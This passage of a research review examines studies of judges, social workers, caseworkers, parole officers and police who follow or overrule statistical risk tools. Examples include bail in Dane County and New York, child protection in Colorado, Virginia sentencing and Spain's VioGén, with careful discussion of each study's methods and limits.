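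The method assumes that the printout affected defendants only through the choice between a signature bond and cash bail. This may not be exactly true, because the printout also recommended a level of supervision, and the lawyers on both sides could read it.

### The final results from Dane County

In January 2024, after a two-year follow-up, Danser, Greiner and colleagues published the final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. It found that the printout had moved decisions modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 for new crime, 45 per cent received a signature bond when the printout was available and 58 per cent when it was not. An increase in cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference.

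Outcomes hardly differed between the two groups. Police arrested 28 per cent of defendants for a new crime in the group with the printout and 27 per cent in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There were also no significant differences in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

Danser and colleagues tentatively suggest two explanations. The PSA may have predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only slightly more often than people with low scores. Bail decisions may also have had little effect on behaviour. The team estimates that only about 5 per cent of defendants would misbehave under one bail decision but not under another.

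If that estimate is right, a judge could make many more "correct" decisions while preventing hardly any crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues' accuracy measure counts cash bail as correct if the defendant would have misbehaved on a signature bond, even if he would have done the same after paying bail.

The printout may also have made bail decisions more consistent, a benefit that none of these measures capture. In interim data on 2,262 arrests, Greiner and colleagues found that the type and amount of bail varied much less when the judge had the printout. If she was treating similar defendants more alike, the advice had some value even though it prevented no crime.

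### Child protection in Colorado

A trial in child protection, using a tool that made no recommendation, had more encouraging results. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes the trial, which took place in a large Colorado county where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They investigate about 30 per cent of reports. The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children.

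The tool used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years. Workers saw the result as a score from 1 to 20, where 15 meant a chance of about 14 per cent and 20 meant 48 per cent. The tool relied mainly on records of the family's past contact with child protection, nearly all of which workers could look up themselves.

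The score did not take the new allegation into account, and the workers' training stressed that the score could not decide a case. State law requires an investigation when a caller clearly alleges sexual abuse, even if the child has no history and a low score. If what the caller describes is not legally abuse or neglect, no investigation is needed, even for a child with a long history and a high score.

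Grimon and Mills randomised by household, and a family stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. Teams recorded the score in at least 73 per cent of cases where it was available. To measure harm, the researchers used statewide hospital records. Their index combined six kinds of visit that can indicate maltreatment, including injuries, emergencies and exposure to drugs.

| Outcome | Change when teams had the tool | Probability of a gap this large if the tool had no effect |
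|---|---|---|
| Average on the harm index | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 4.6% |
| Hospital admissions for injury | 21% fewer | 6.8% |
| Visits with a diagnosis of maltreatment | 16% fewer | 58.5% |
| Children in the worst 1% of the harm index | 60% fewer | 0.4% |

The estimated 21 per cent fall in injuries is uncertain, as the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 43 per cent to a rise of 2 per cent. Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit in advance but not how to combine them, although other ways of combining them gave broadly similar results. They also did not plan the comparison of the worst 1 per cent in advance.

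The result also depends heavily on a few children. The group with the tool had about 20 fewer children in the worst 1 per cent, where harm ranged from 2.6 to 29 standard deviations above average. Having 20 fewer children at about six standard deviations each would account for the whole average improvement. Preventing severe harm to 20 children would be a major achievement, but a result that depends on so few could be quite different in a second trial.

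### Using a score without following it

The Colorado teams investigated about the same share of children with the tool as without it, and they investigated high-scoring children no more often than low-scoring ones. Their results therefore did not come from following the score. Teams with the tool ​picked different children at a given level of risk. Investigators found injuries on 11 per cent of the children referred to them by teams with the tool, compared with 6 per cent for teams without it.

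Teams working without the tool had no recommendation to overrule, but leaving a child with a score of 20 uninvestigated is close to overruling one. The children these teams left uninvestigated despite that score went on to suffer harm 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.1 when teams had the tool. With the tool, teams seem to have become better at recognising which high-scoring children they could safely leave uninvestigated, though the difference falls just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

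In their meeting notes, teams with the tool wrote more often about siblings and custody, and more often used words such as "new" and "prior" that relate an allegation to a family's past. Grimon and Mills think the tool helped because the score saved workers from piecing together the family's history and let them focus more on the allegation. The benefits came almost entirely from complicated cases, such as those that took at least 15 minutes to discuss.

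Lee and colleagues cite a randomised trial at Georgia State University in which researchers estimated that about two-thirds of student advisers' interventions plausibly drew on information from outside the algorithm.

### Colorado's workers compared with the tool alone

The law ruled out a group of families for whom the tool alone decided, so Grimon and Mills simulated one. They took the children whose teams had no tool, ranked them by score and supposed that the agency investigated the top 30 per cent. They then estimated how much harm each child would have suffered:

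- If the team had made the same choice as this rule, they used what actually happened to the child.
- If the team had investigated a child whom the rule would leave alone, they assumed that the child would have done just as well without the investigation. This favours the tool.
- If the rule would investigate a child whom the team had left alone, they subtracted an assumed benefit from the harm that the child later suffered. They repeated the calculation for a range of benefits.

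Workers with the tool did better than this best case for the tool alone for any benefit up to one standard deviation, a range the researchers consider realistic. They conclude in the abstract that people and algorithm together would outperform automation, but in the body of the paper they describe the two results as "statistically indistinguishable". The safer conclusion is that workers with the tool probably did at least as well as the tool would have done alone.

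Even that estimate could be wrong, because the calculation assumes that every extra investigation brings the same benefit, up to the point where no harm remains. If investigations help high-scoring children more than others, the tool alone would do better than estimated. But investigations might help high-scoring children less, since the agency had already investigated 30 per cent of the highest-scoring children in the previous year and another visit may add little. The workers' advantage also depends on the trial's main result, which rests on the same few badly harmed children.

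The tool was also easy to outperform because it ranked children without using what the caller had said. An agency automating these decisions would try to include the allegation. Grimon and Mills calculate that a rule with perfect foresight would outperform workers using the tool if an investigation reduces harm by more than half a standard deviation. No real tool could perform as well as that rule, but a better tool than the one tested might come closer.

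Comparing which families the agency would investigate requires fewer assumptions. The tool alone would have sent investigators to significantly more Hispanic and low-income families than teams without it did. There was no sign that it would have reduced harm more than workers using the tool did. The tool may have corrected a bias among the workers. Teams without it investigated low-scoring Black children far more often than other low-scoring children, while teams with it investigated both groups at similar rates. But only 170 children in the trial were recorded as Black, so the size of that change is very uncertain.

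### What may have made the Colorado tool work

Grimon and Mills credit several design choices. Workers knew what went into the score, so they understood that it summarised only the past. The tool did not use the allegation, so workers had important information that the score did not reflect. They also discussed each case as a team until everyone agreed.

Knowing what the score contained may have protected workers from correlation neglect, which here means counting the same evidence twice. Almost everything behind the score was also in files they could read, so they could otherwise have mistaken the score for new evidence.

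The trial cannot show how much any of these choices mattered, because they applied to every team. Larger teams did not get clearly better results for children than smaller ones, and no one worked alone. The county kept the allegation out of the tool partly by choice and partly because the state's servers did not hold the text of new reports. This guaranteed that workers had something to add, but it also made the tool weaker than it might have been. The practice is a questionable one to copy, because an agency should care more about children's safety than about whether its staff and its software each contribute something.

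A second trial suggests that a score can also help when officials follow it more closely. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026) studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. When supervisors received a risk score, foster placements and services increased for children at the highest predicted risk and changed little for the rest. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and there was no evidence that racial disparities widened. Fewer reports may mean less maltreatment, but moving a child to a foster home also changes who can notice and report it. The Colorado trial used hospital records, which are less affected by this problem.

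### Predictions of unemployment in Switzerland

In the Swiss canton of Fribourg, caseworkers responded to predictions of how long job seekers would be unemployed by doing the opposite of what the employment service wanted. The service hoped they would give early help to people who faced a long time out of work. Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, analysed an experiment from 2013–14 with 3,183 job seekers and 86 caseworkers. After the first meeting with a job seeker, the caseworker recorded how long she expected the person to be unemployed. Each caseworker saw a statistical model's prediction for a random half of her clients.

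Caseworkers who saw a short prediction (90 days or less) were more likely to arrange a second meeting within 30 days. These clients left unemployment sooner than similar clients whose caseworkers saw no prediction, and their later earnings were no lower. Clients with long predictions saw no such improvement.

Arni and Körtner suggest that caseworkers arranged the extra meetings because the prediction acted as a target. If a supervisor knows that the model predicted 80 days, a caseworker may have to explain why her client is still unemployed after 120. In a simple version of their model, a caseworker who expects a client to need 100 days must work hard enough to cut that by 20 per cent to meet a target of 80 days, and by 40 per cent to meet a target of 60. If the target seems out of reach, she has little reason to try. This fits their finding that the extra meetings were most common when the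 caseworker also expected a short spell of unemployment. The meetings do not seem to reflect a general preference for easy clients, because when caseworkers saw no prediction, they did not arrange more meetings with the clients they themselves expected to find work quickly.

Albright explained the Kentucky findings by arguing that a recommendation protects judges from blame when they follow it. A prediction that supervisors can see may instead expose officials to blame, because they can no longer use the difficulty of a case as an excuse. The two systems could therefore lead officials to different decisions even if both used the same statistics.

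The experiment randomly assigned clients within each caseworker's caseload, which makes the comparison fair. But it did not vary whether supervisors could see the predictions, so the explanation remains untested. Arni and Körtner examined four kinds of caseworker effort and found the pattern in only one of them, meetings, which makes a chance result more likely.

The model's predictions were very poor, explaining less than 1 per cent of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, while the caseworkers' own forecasts explained 3.3 per cent. Clients predicted to find work quickly were therefore hardly easier to place than anyone else, and caseworkers would have been right to ignore the model. Among caseworkers who reported their expectations again about three months later, the predictions had changed those expectations only modestly. But the predictions changed which clients caseworkers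 met. An agency that checks only whether staff agree with a tool would miss this effect.

### Two scores for the same college applicant

In the admissions experiment by Lee and colleagues, described earlier, officers saw a score from one of two models, one trained on a single year of past decisions and the other on two. They were not shown how uncertain the score was, although the paper's title refers to algorithmic uncertainty. The two models' scores, on a scale from 1 to 10, differed for 73 per cent of applicants, and the average difference across all applicants was 1.5 points.

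Among applicants on whom the models disagreed, showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a plausible range from about −0.2 to 1.1. Only about 4 per cent of these applicants were admitted, so an effect at the top of the range would raise their chances by about a quarter. The experiment therefore rules out an effect that is large in percentage points, but not one that would matter to an applicant.

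Officers did admit more of the applicants with high scores, but this does not show that they used the scores, because the researchers had trained both models to predict admissions officers' decisions. Officers may have ignored the scores, or they may have considered them but given little weight to a difference of a point or two. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Every application came with a score, so the experiment also cannot show whether providing scores changed decisions. It cannot show whether officers would have chosen better by giving the scores more weight either, because selective admissions have no agreed right answer.

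## Court records of judges who overrule

Few courts have run a randomised trial of a risk tool. Researchers have more often studied courts that assign cases to judges almost at random, and used lenient judges' records to fill in some outcomes missing from strict judges'.

### Lenient and strict judges in New York

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used this method to estimate what an algorithm could have achieved in New York City's bail courts. They had records of about 758,000 bail decisions from 2008 to 2013 and trained a machine learning model on the recorded facts, but the judges never saw its predictions.

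Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The records show how the lenient judge's 90 behaved. The researchers remove the ten that the algorithm rates riskiest, as if it had detained them, and compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judge released. If fewer of the algorithm's 80 missed court, the algorithm chose its ten extra detentions better than the strict judge chose hers. Some of that advantage may come from the lenient judge's choices, though, because she may have used private information to choose the first ten people to detain.

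A simulation for the whole city also has to include people whom even the most lenient judges detained. Nobody knows how they would have behaved if released, so Kleinberg and colleagues tried several assumptions. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the algorithm could have cut crime (mainly failures to appear in court) by up to 24.7 per cent, or detention by up to 41.9 per cent. It could have narrowed racial gaps at the same time.

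The judges had most trouble with high-risk defendants, releasing people with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as people with a 48 per cent risk. Strict judges took their extra detentions from all levels of risk, not just from the riskiest people. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced a minor charge and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model trained to imitate the judges prevented more crime than they did, which suggests that much of the unpredictability in their decisions was noise.

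One objection is that the judges may have had good reasons that the algorithm didn't account for, such as a preference for leniency with young people or something they learned in the courtroom. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test that allows for both. It checks whether any private information, combined with any preferences based on a few chosen characteristics such as race and age, could make a judge's decisions consistent with accurate predictions.

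Suppose a judge releases some defendants from the riskiest tenth of an age group, and 40 per cent of them miss court. Her threshold for detention must be at least 40 per cent. She also detains some people from the least risky tenth of the same group. More lenient judges released nearly everyone in that tenth, and their results show that at most 15 per cent of the people she detained would have missed court, so her threshold must be 15 per cent or lower. No threshold meets both conditions, so she must have misjudged the risk, whatever she learned in the courtroom.

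Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied this test to the 25 judges with the most cases in the New York records, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. Twelve of the 25 failed when the test allowed preferences to depend on race and age, and five still failed after a strict correction for testing so many judges at once. These figures are minimums, because a judge can predict badly and still pass the test. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, at least 16 of the 25 failed.

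The clearest mistakes all involved defendants in the riskiest fifth or the least risky fifth. Judges treated these two groups as more alike than they were. For defendants in between, judges' decisions were consistent with accurate prediction. The fact-checking experiment found the same pattern, with people losing accuracy when they overruled the machine's most confident ratings. This pattern supports the case for selective automation.

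Rambachan and Ludwig also simulated a statistical rule that decided every case in place of the judges who had failed the test. The rule did better than the judges for most of the weights the researchers placed on needless detention, but in a middle range it did no better, and sometimes worse. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the rule had a clearer advantage when it replaced judges only where they made systematic mistakes.

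The test still depends on an assumption about preferences. If judges dislike detaining parents, and parents are more likely to miss court, that preference could look like bad prediction in the test. The judges had not seen the researchers' algorithm, so neither study can show how they would have responded to its advice.

### Comparing judges and a tool at the same release rate

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases handled by 62 judges who had a tool's advice, in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool, a points system, recommends detention only for people with the highest score for risk of new crime, about 16 per cent of defendants. Judges overruled 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

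To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate:

1. **They fixed the release rate.** If a judge releases 80 per cent of defendants, they compare her with a version of the algorithm that releases the 80 per cent with the lowest scores. If she overrules the tool only because she wants to release more or fewer people, she will release the same people as this version.
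2. **They estimated how that 80 per cent would have behaved.** Some of these people were detained, so their behaviour is unknown. For defendants with scores below the cutoff, the researchers plotted each judge's release rate against the share of the people she released who went on to miss court or be arrested. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a judge who releases everybody. Such a judge would leave no missing outcomes.
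3. **They repeated this for many cutoffs.** The result is a curve showing the algorithm's misconduct rate at every release rate from just under 70 per cent to 100 per cent.
4. **They compared each judge with the curve.** They then corrected for chance, because some judges with few cases will look very good or very bad by luck.

If a judge releases the same share of defendants as the algorithm would, then each time she overrules it to detain someone, she must also overrule it to release someone else. She does better than the algorithm only if the people she detains against its recommendation are riskier than those she releases against it.

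On average, the judges' swaps raised misconduct among the people they released by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, compared with following the algorithm. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. An estimated 69 per cent did worse than they would have done by choosing people at random, but this figure is much less certain than the 90 per cent, with a plausible range from about 42 to 97 per cent.

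Judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released, or about 13 people, missed court or were arrested. If judges had released all 100, the estimated rate would have been 14.7 per cent, or nearly 15 people. Releasing everyone would therefore have lowered the rate but added one or two cases. By this estimate, the 17 defendants whom judges detained were less risky on average than those they released. The estimate for these 17 is very rough, because an error of two percentage points in the 14.7 per cent could change their number of cases to none or to three or four.

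The main result held up well when the researchers changed their assumptions. In one version, they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge at each cutoff and made the assumptions most favourable to the judges about everyone else. At least 87 per cent of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The share was 91 per cent when the researchers weighted offences by their cost to society, and at least 74 per cent in every group of defendants they examined, including groups divided by age, race and seriousness of the charge. When the researchers used a more sophisticated machine learning model, 95 per cent of judges did worse than the model.

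The differences between judges were not just luck. A judge who appeared one point worse than the algorithm in the first half of her cases was, on average, 0.69 points worse in the second half. However, the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise for a court to use in deciding who may overrule the tool.

The judges in this city also had unusually little private information. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which was held by video and lasted less than five minutes. The prosecutor was almost never there, and defence lawyers said very little. Judges who hear full arguments from both sides may have better reasons to overrule a tool, though they will also hear more irrelevant information.

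### What the better judges did differently

To study the differences, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into two groups. The weaker group contained those at least 90 per cent likely to be worse than the algorithm. The stronger group contained everyone else, and so included some judges who probably did slightly worse than the algorithm.

The stronger and weaker judges used the recorded facts in much the same way. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the facts available to the tool, and the two models performed almost identically, both slightly worse than the tool. The stronger judges did better than their model, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups must therefore come mostly from what judges added to the recorded facts, which was useful information for the stronger judges and noise for the weaker ones.

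Some of that noise was in the written report. Weaker judges were more likely than stronger ones to detain people who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though neither predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people accused of violence against an adult and people whose report noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, though both predicted misconduct.

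The weaker judges also reacted more strongly to unrelated cases. Sometimes a judge heard the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, usually granted by a different judge. Over the next four shifts, weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while stronger judges' rate hardly changed. A graph in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) shows the weaker judges' rate down about 12 points two shifts after the event. Across all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants, and most of it came from detaining people whom the tool recommended releasing. Misconduct did not fall noticeably. Release rates were back to normal by the fourth shift, which suggests that the judges had not learned anything lasting about risk.

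The two groups also set different release conditions. Weaker judges were 9.9 points more likely to require money bail. Stronger judges more often ordered supervision before trial, treatment for drug or alcohol problems, or no contact with a victim. This complicates the comparison with the algorithm. If supervision or treatment reduces misconduct, some of the stronger judges' advantage may come from ordering it rather than from better predicting who would commit misconduct.

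The researchers also asked judges to rate the importance of 19 factors in deciding whether to set money bail, and 28 replied. Stronger and weaker judges gave similar weight to the facts the tool uses, such as past failures to appear. But the weaker judges said they gave more weight to the defendant's race, and the stronger ones to mental health, drug use and ability to pay. With so few replies, these differences are only just large enough to rule out chance.

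Angelova and colleagues found little that would help a court identify good judges in advance. Experience, sex, race, political party and having a law degree made no clear difference. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group. This was the only clear result among the eight characteristics they tested, so it needs confirming elsewhere.

### Sentencing and young offenders in Virginia

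Sentencing judges may have aims other than preventing misconduct, unlike the bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied a points system that Virginia introduced in the early 2000s. The system recommended diverting people convicted of non-violent felonies from jail or prison if they had low scores.

Judges gave diversion to fewer than half of the people for whom the tool recommended it, but the tool still influenced their decisions. People whose scores just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

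Stevenson and Doleac estimated the tool's overall effect by comparing offenders who were eligible for it with those who were not, before and after Virginia introduced it. Sentences became longer for people with high scores and shorter for those with low scores, while total imprisonment stayed about the same. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the tool had helped judges imprison the right people. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

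The main reason given for these overrulings is the defendant's age. Young people reoffend more often, so the tool gave them higher scores, but courts have long treated young defendants leniently because they consider them less to blame. The tool raised the chance of imprisonment for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had always followed it, the increase would have been 15 points. Many of these overrulings were probably deliberate decisions to put another aim ahead of preventing crime, so they can't be counted as errors of prediction.

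Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges are also reluctant to jail young people before trial. If so, Kleinberg and colleagues may have overestimated how badly New York's judges predict. Rambachan's test largely resolves this objection, because it allowed for judges treating defendants over and under 25 differently, and five of the 25 judges still failed.

In a later version of their study, Stevenson and Doleac ran a rough simulation of what would have happened if judges had always followed the tool. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, it suggested less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending, which was broadly the trade-off the legislature had wanted. But the simulation assumed that people in prison would, if released, have behaved like released people with the same score, so it may understate the rise in reoffending.

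Virginia's tool for sex offenders was intended to lengthen sentences, but sentences became shorter on average. A high score allowed judges to exceed the usual maximum in the sentencing guidelines, and the tool never recommended shorter sentences. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score made leniency less politically risky for judges, because they could point to the score if the person offended again.

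### The effect of a recommendation in Kentucky

Albright explains the response of Kentucky's judges in a similar way, and the timing of the state's 2011 law let her test the explanation. If a recommendation matters only because it gives judges information about risk, adding one should change nothing when judges already know the defendant's risk level. If it also protects them from blame, they should become more lenient wherever the recommendation is lenient.

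After the law took effect, judges made lenient decisions about 50 per cent more often for low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the trend for high-risk ones. The recommendation doesn't account for all of that increase, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some may have ignored before. Albright therefore looked at the line between low and moderate risk, where the risk level changes but the recommendation doesn't. A jump in judges' decisions there shows that they were using the levels. She compared the jump before and after the law, and estimated that judges had already used the levels in about 80 per cent of cases. Allowing for the other 20 per cent reduced her estimate of the recommendation's effect to 30 to 40 per cent, the figure given earlier for cases near the line between moderate and high risk.

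As a second check, she looked at people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors. Judges should hardly need the form to see that these people are low-risk, but lenient decisions for them still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Megan Stevenson studied the same reform in 2018, but she measured the whole policy's effect. Albright also mentions a study of American immigration detention in which releases fell by half after the authorities removed release recommendations from their tool. The tool's predictions changed at the same time, so that study can't separate the effects of the two changes.

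These results show that recommendations change judges' decisions, but not whether they improve them. They also show that an override rate counts only the disagreements that remain after the recommendation has influenced judges. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city overruled 18 per cent of recommendations, but the tool had already influenced their decisions, since the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

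### Judges who follow often and judges before elections

Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, compared judges by how often they followed recommendations to release defendants. Fifteen per cent of judges followed fewer than 40 per cent of these recommendations, and 22 per cent followed more than 70 per cent. When judges overruled a tool, they often did so because they gave criminal history and the seriousness of the charge more weight than the tool did. Judges' age, former job and area helped predict how often they followed the recommendations, but the researchers could not explain half of the variation with anything they could observe.

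Judges who often followed release recommendations released more than three times as many defendants as judges who seldom did. Yet the share of all defendants, released or detained, who reoffended did not differ between the two groups. Since people can't commit crimes in the community while they are in jail, either the stricter judges were mostly detaining people who would not have offended, or detention made some people more likely to offend afterwards. In both cases, by overruling the recommendations, these judges kept people in jail without making the public safer.

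This conclusion holds only if the two groups of judges had similar defendants, which is important to check because a judge's area predicts how often she follows the tool. The result also applies only to harsh overrulings, so it gives no reason for judges to follow recommendations to detain.

Anwar and colleagues found that racial gaps in detention were smaller where judges followed the tool more often. In New York City, a study by the Data Collaborative for Justice found that judges were more likely to ignore their tool's release recommendations for Black defendants, according to Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention*. Stevenson and Doleac found no clear change in racial gaps across Virginia as a whole, but the gaps grew in the courts where the tool had the most influence. Black defendants had higher scores on average, and judges were more likely to be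 lenient with high-scoring white defendants than with Black defendants who had the same scores.

Following a tool more often does not always improve decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing competitive elections became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the election, but misconduct by defendants hardly changed. The judges returned to normal shortly after the election.

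The judges had the same tool before and after the election, but releasing someone who then committed a crime was a greater political risk in the weeks before it. During those weeks, the judges detained more people with little benefit, but an agency that measured performance by the override rate would have recorded an improvement.

### Parole officers in Georgia

Parole avoids part of the selective labels problem because everyone on parole lives in the community, so researchers can observe whether they reoffend. Assamidanov and Powell (2023), in *Striking a Balance*, studied people released from Georgia's prisons between 2013 and 2015. Powell works for the state agency that supervises parole. An algorithm scored each person from 1 to 10 and used the score to recommend standard, high or specialised supervision. Parole officers could choose another level.

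The study covers 8,352 people with scores next to one of the two thresholds. Officers overruled the algorithm in about 26 per cent of these cases, choosing stricter supervision for 1,254 people and lighter supervision for 941.

| Officer's decision | People | Arrested again within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the algorithm | 6,157 | 62% |
| Chose stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Chose lighter supervision | 941 | 63% |

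After adjusting for differences between the groups, Assamidanov and Powell estimate that stricter supervision reduced rearrests by 5 to 8 percentage points. Lighter supervision had no clear effect on rearrests. They conclude that officers used their discretion well, preventing crime when they chose stricter supervision and saving effort when they chose lighter supervision.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The paper relies on the random assignment of officers to parolees, which would let a study compare the parolees of officers who often overrule the algorithm with those of officers who seldom do. But the main estimates compare parolees whose officers overruled the algorithm with parolees whose officers followed it, and officers did not decide at random when to overrule it.

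Assamidanov and Powell argue that this makes the lower rearrest rate more convincing evidence of a benefit, since officers presumably chose stricter supervision for people they considered dangerous. However, these people were older on average and had fewer past arrests for drug and property crimes, though more for violence. Someone with that history may be less likely than the average parolee to be rearrested for any crime. When the researchers adjusted for criminal history, the estimated benefit fell from 8 points to 6, as one would expect if officers had chosen people with a lower risk of rearrest. Unrecorded differences could explain some of the remaining gap.

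Even if stricter supervision prevented arrests, it may have worked just as well for people the officers did not choose. To show that officers have useful private information, a study would have to find that the people they chose benefited more than others with the same score would have.

### Why the Dane County judge compares well

The judge in the Dane County trial did at least as well as the tool's recommendations, and nine in ten judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their tool, but the two studies compare different things.

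| Study | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Could an algorithm have chosen better than judges who never saw its predictions? |
| Rambachan and Ludwig | Can any private information or reasonable preference explain those judges' choices? |
| Angelova and colleagues | Do judges who see a tool's advice rank defendants better than the tool does? |
| Stevenson and Doleac | What changes when judges receive a tool? |
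| Albright | How much does a recommendation change decisions when judges already have the score? |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues (Dane County) | Did the judge decide better than the recommendations as they stood? |

In the last comparison, the judge gets credit for setting a better threshold. Of 100 hypothetical defendants, 20 would misbehave if released. A tool recommends detaining 40, including 14 of those 20. A judge who overrules the tool freely detains 20, including five who would misbehave.

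| | People detained | Detained needlessly | Released and misbehaved | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool's recommendations as they stand | 40 | 26 | 6 | 32 |
| Judge | 20 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Tool, detaining only its 20 riskiest | 20 | 11 | 11 | 22 |

The judge makes fewer errors than she would by following the tool's recommendations, so a study like the one in Dane County would favour her. But the tool is much better at ranking defendants. If the court raised the tool's threshold until it detained as many people as she does, the tool would make eight fewer errors than she does. A study that compared them at equal release rates would therefore find that her overrulings did harm.

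Dane County's formula, like the tool in this example, was harsher than the judge. In the mid-Atlantic city, the tool was about as harsh as the average judge. It recommended detention for about 16 per cent of defendants and judges detained 17 per cent, so the judges had little to gain by correcting its threshold.

The tools also differed in quality. Dane County's score predicted missed court dates so badly that a judge would lose little by overruling it. The mid-Atlantic city built its tool from records of its own defendants and updated it several times, and the tool was nearly as accurate there as a more sophisticated machine learning model.

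The Dane County results also come from a single judge, so they can't show how her colleagues would have done. If one judge in ten can beat a good tool, she may be one of them, but an ordinary judge might also have beaten the formula used there.

A court deciding whether to make its judges follow the existing recommendations needs a comparison like Dane County's, which tests those recommendations as they stand. If the court is willing to change the threshold first, it needs a comparison at equal release rates, which shows whether the judges would still improve on the recommendations.

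## How often officials and clinicians overrule systems in daily use

Outside the courts, published override rates range from under 1 per cent to about three-quarters. Some of the most quoted figures are older and narrower in scope than they look, so it matters who counted the overrides, when, and which recommendations they included.

### Spain's VioGén and the 95 per cent

When a woman in Spain reports her partner or former partner for violence, the police use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely he is to attack her again. The Interior Ministry launched it in 2007 everywhere except Catalonia and the Basque Country. By January 2025 the police had made more than seven million assessments of over 831,500 women, according to Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025). An officer marks each item on a form as present or absent, for example whether the man used a weapon or the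 woman had recently told him she wanted to leave. The software adds up the weighted answers and assigns one of five risk levels, from negligible to extreme. The police mainly make follow-up calls at the lowest levels, send patrols at higher levels, and provide round-the-clock protection at the extreme level.

Police officers could raise the risk level VioGén assigned but not lower it, and they left it unchanged in 95 per cent of cases, according to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms. Eticas took the figure from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. A Jorge Zurita Bayona is also listed as a contributor to *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book by VioGén's developers, González Álvarez, López Ossorio and Muñoz Rivas, so the count probably came from people close to the programme. In one passage,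 Eticas gives the figure as 95 per cent of officers, which is a different claim, because a few officers might raise scores often while the rest never do.

Spanish officials gave the same figure to the New York Times in 2024, in an investigation that the Malaysian newspaper The Star also carried. They may have counted again or repeated the old number. The tool had changed a good deal in the meantime. The share of active cases at medium risk or above rose from about 6 per cent in 2015 to about 13 per cent in 2021. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reports that since March 2019 the software has also calculated the risk of homicide, which can raise the risk level automatically. The software now makes some of the increases that officers once had to make by hand, so the override rate could fall without officers becoming any less careful.

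According to Interior Ministry figures from 2024, 8 per cent of women whom VioGén placed at negligible risk later reported new harm, as did 14 per cent of those at low risk. Whether officers should have raised more of these scores depends on how bad each kind of error is. By the rule given earlier for unequal harms, raising every low-risk score would do more good than harm if leaving a woman unprotected before an attack is more than about six times as bad as protecting a woman needlessly. For negligible scores, the threshold is between 11 and 12 times. Many people would accept both thresholds. However, the calculation assumes that protection works every time and that the police have enough staff to provide it. A police union told the Times that in some places one officer is responsible for more than 100 victims.

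Eticas reports that VioGén's designers set the risk levels partly to match the resources available for protection. A low score therefore means low priority as well as low estimated risk. If officers raised all the low scores, they would be rejecting the ministry's threshold, and the women in most danger might get less attention.

The Times also examined judicial reports on 98 women whose partners or former partners killed them after a VioGén assessment. The software had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. Each of those ratings was a grave failure, but about 83 per cent of all active cases were rated that low. The two sets of figures cover different years, so comparing them is rough, but it suggests that women with higher ratings were almost four times as likely to be killed as women with lower ones, and so that the ratings had some predictive value. The ministry says that some killings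 took place more than a year after the first assessment, and that in others the killer was a different partner.

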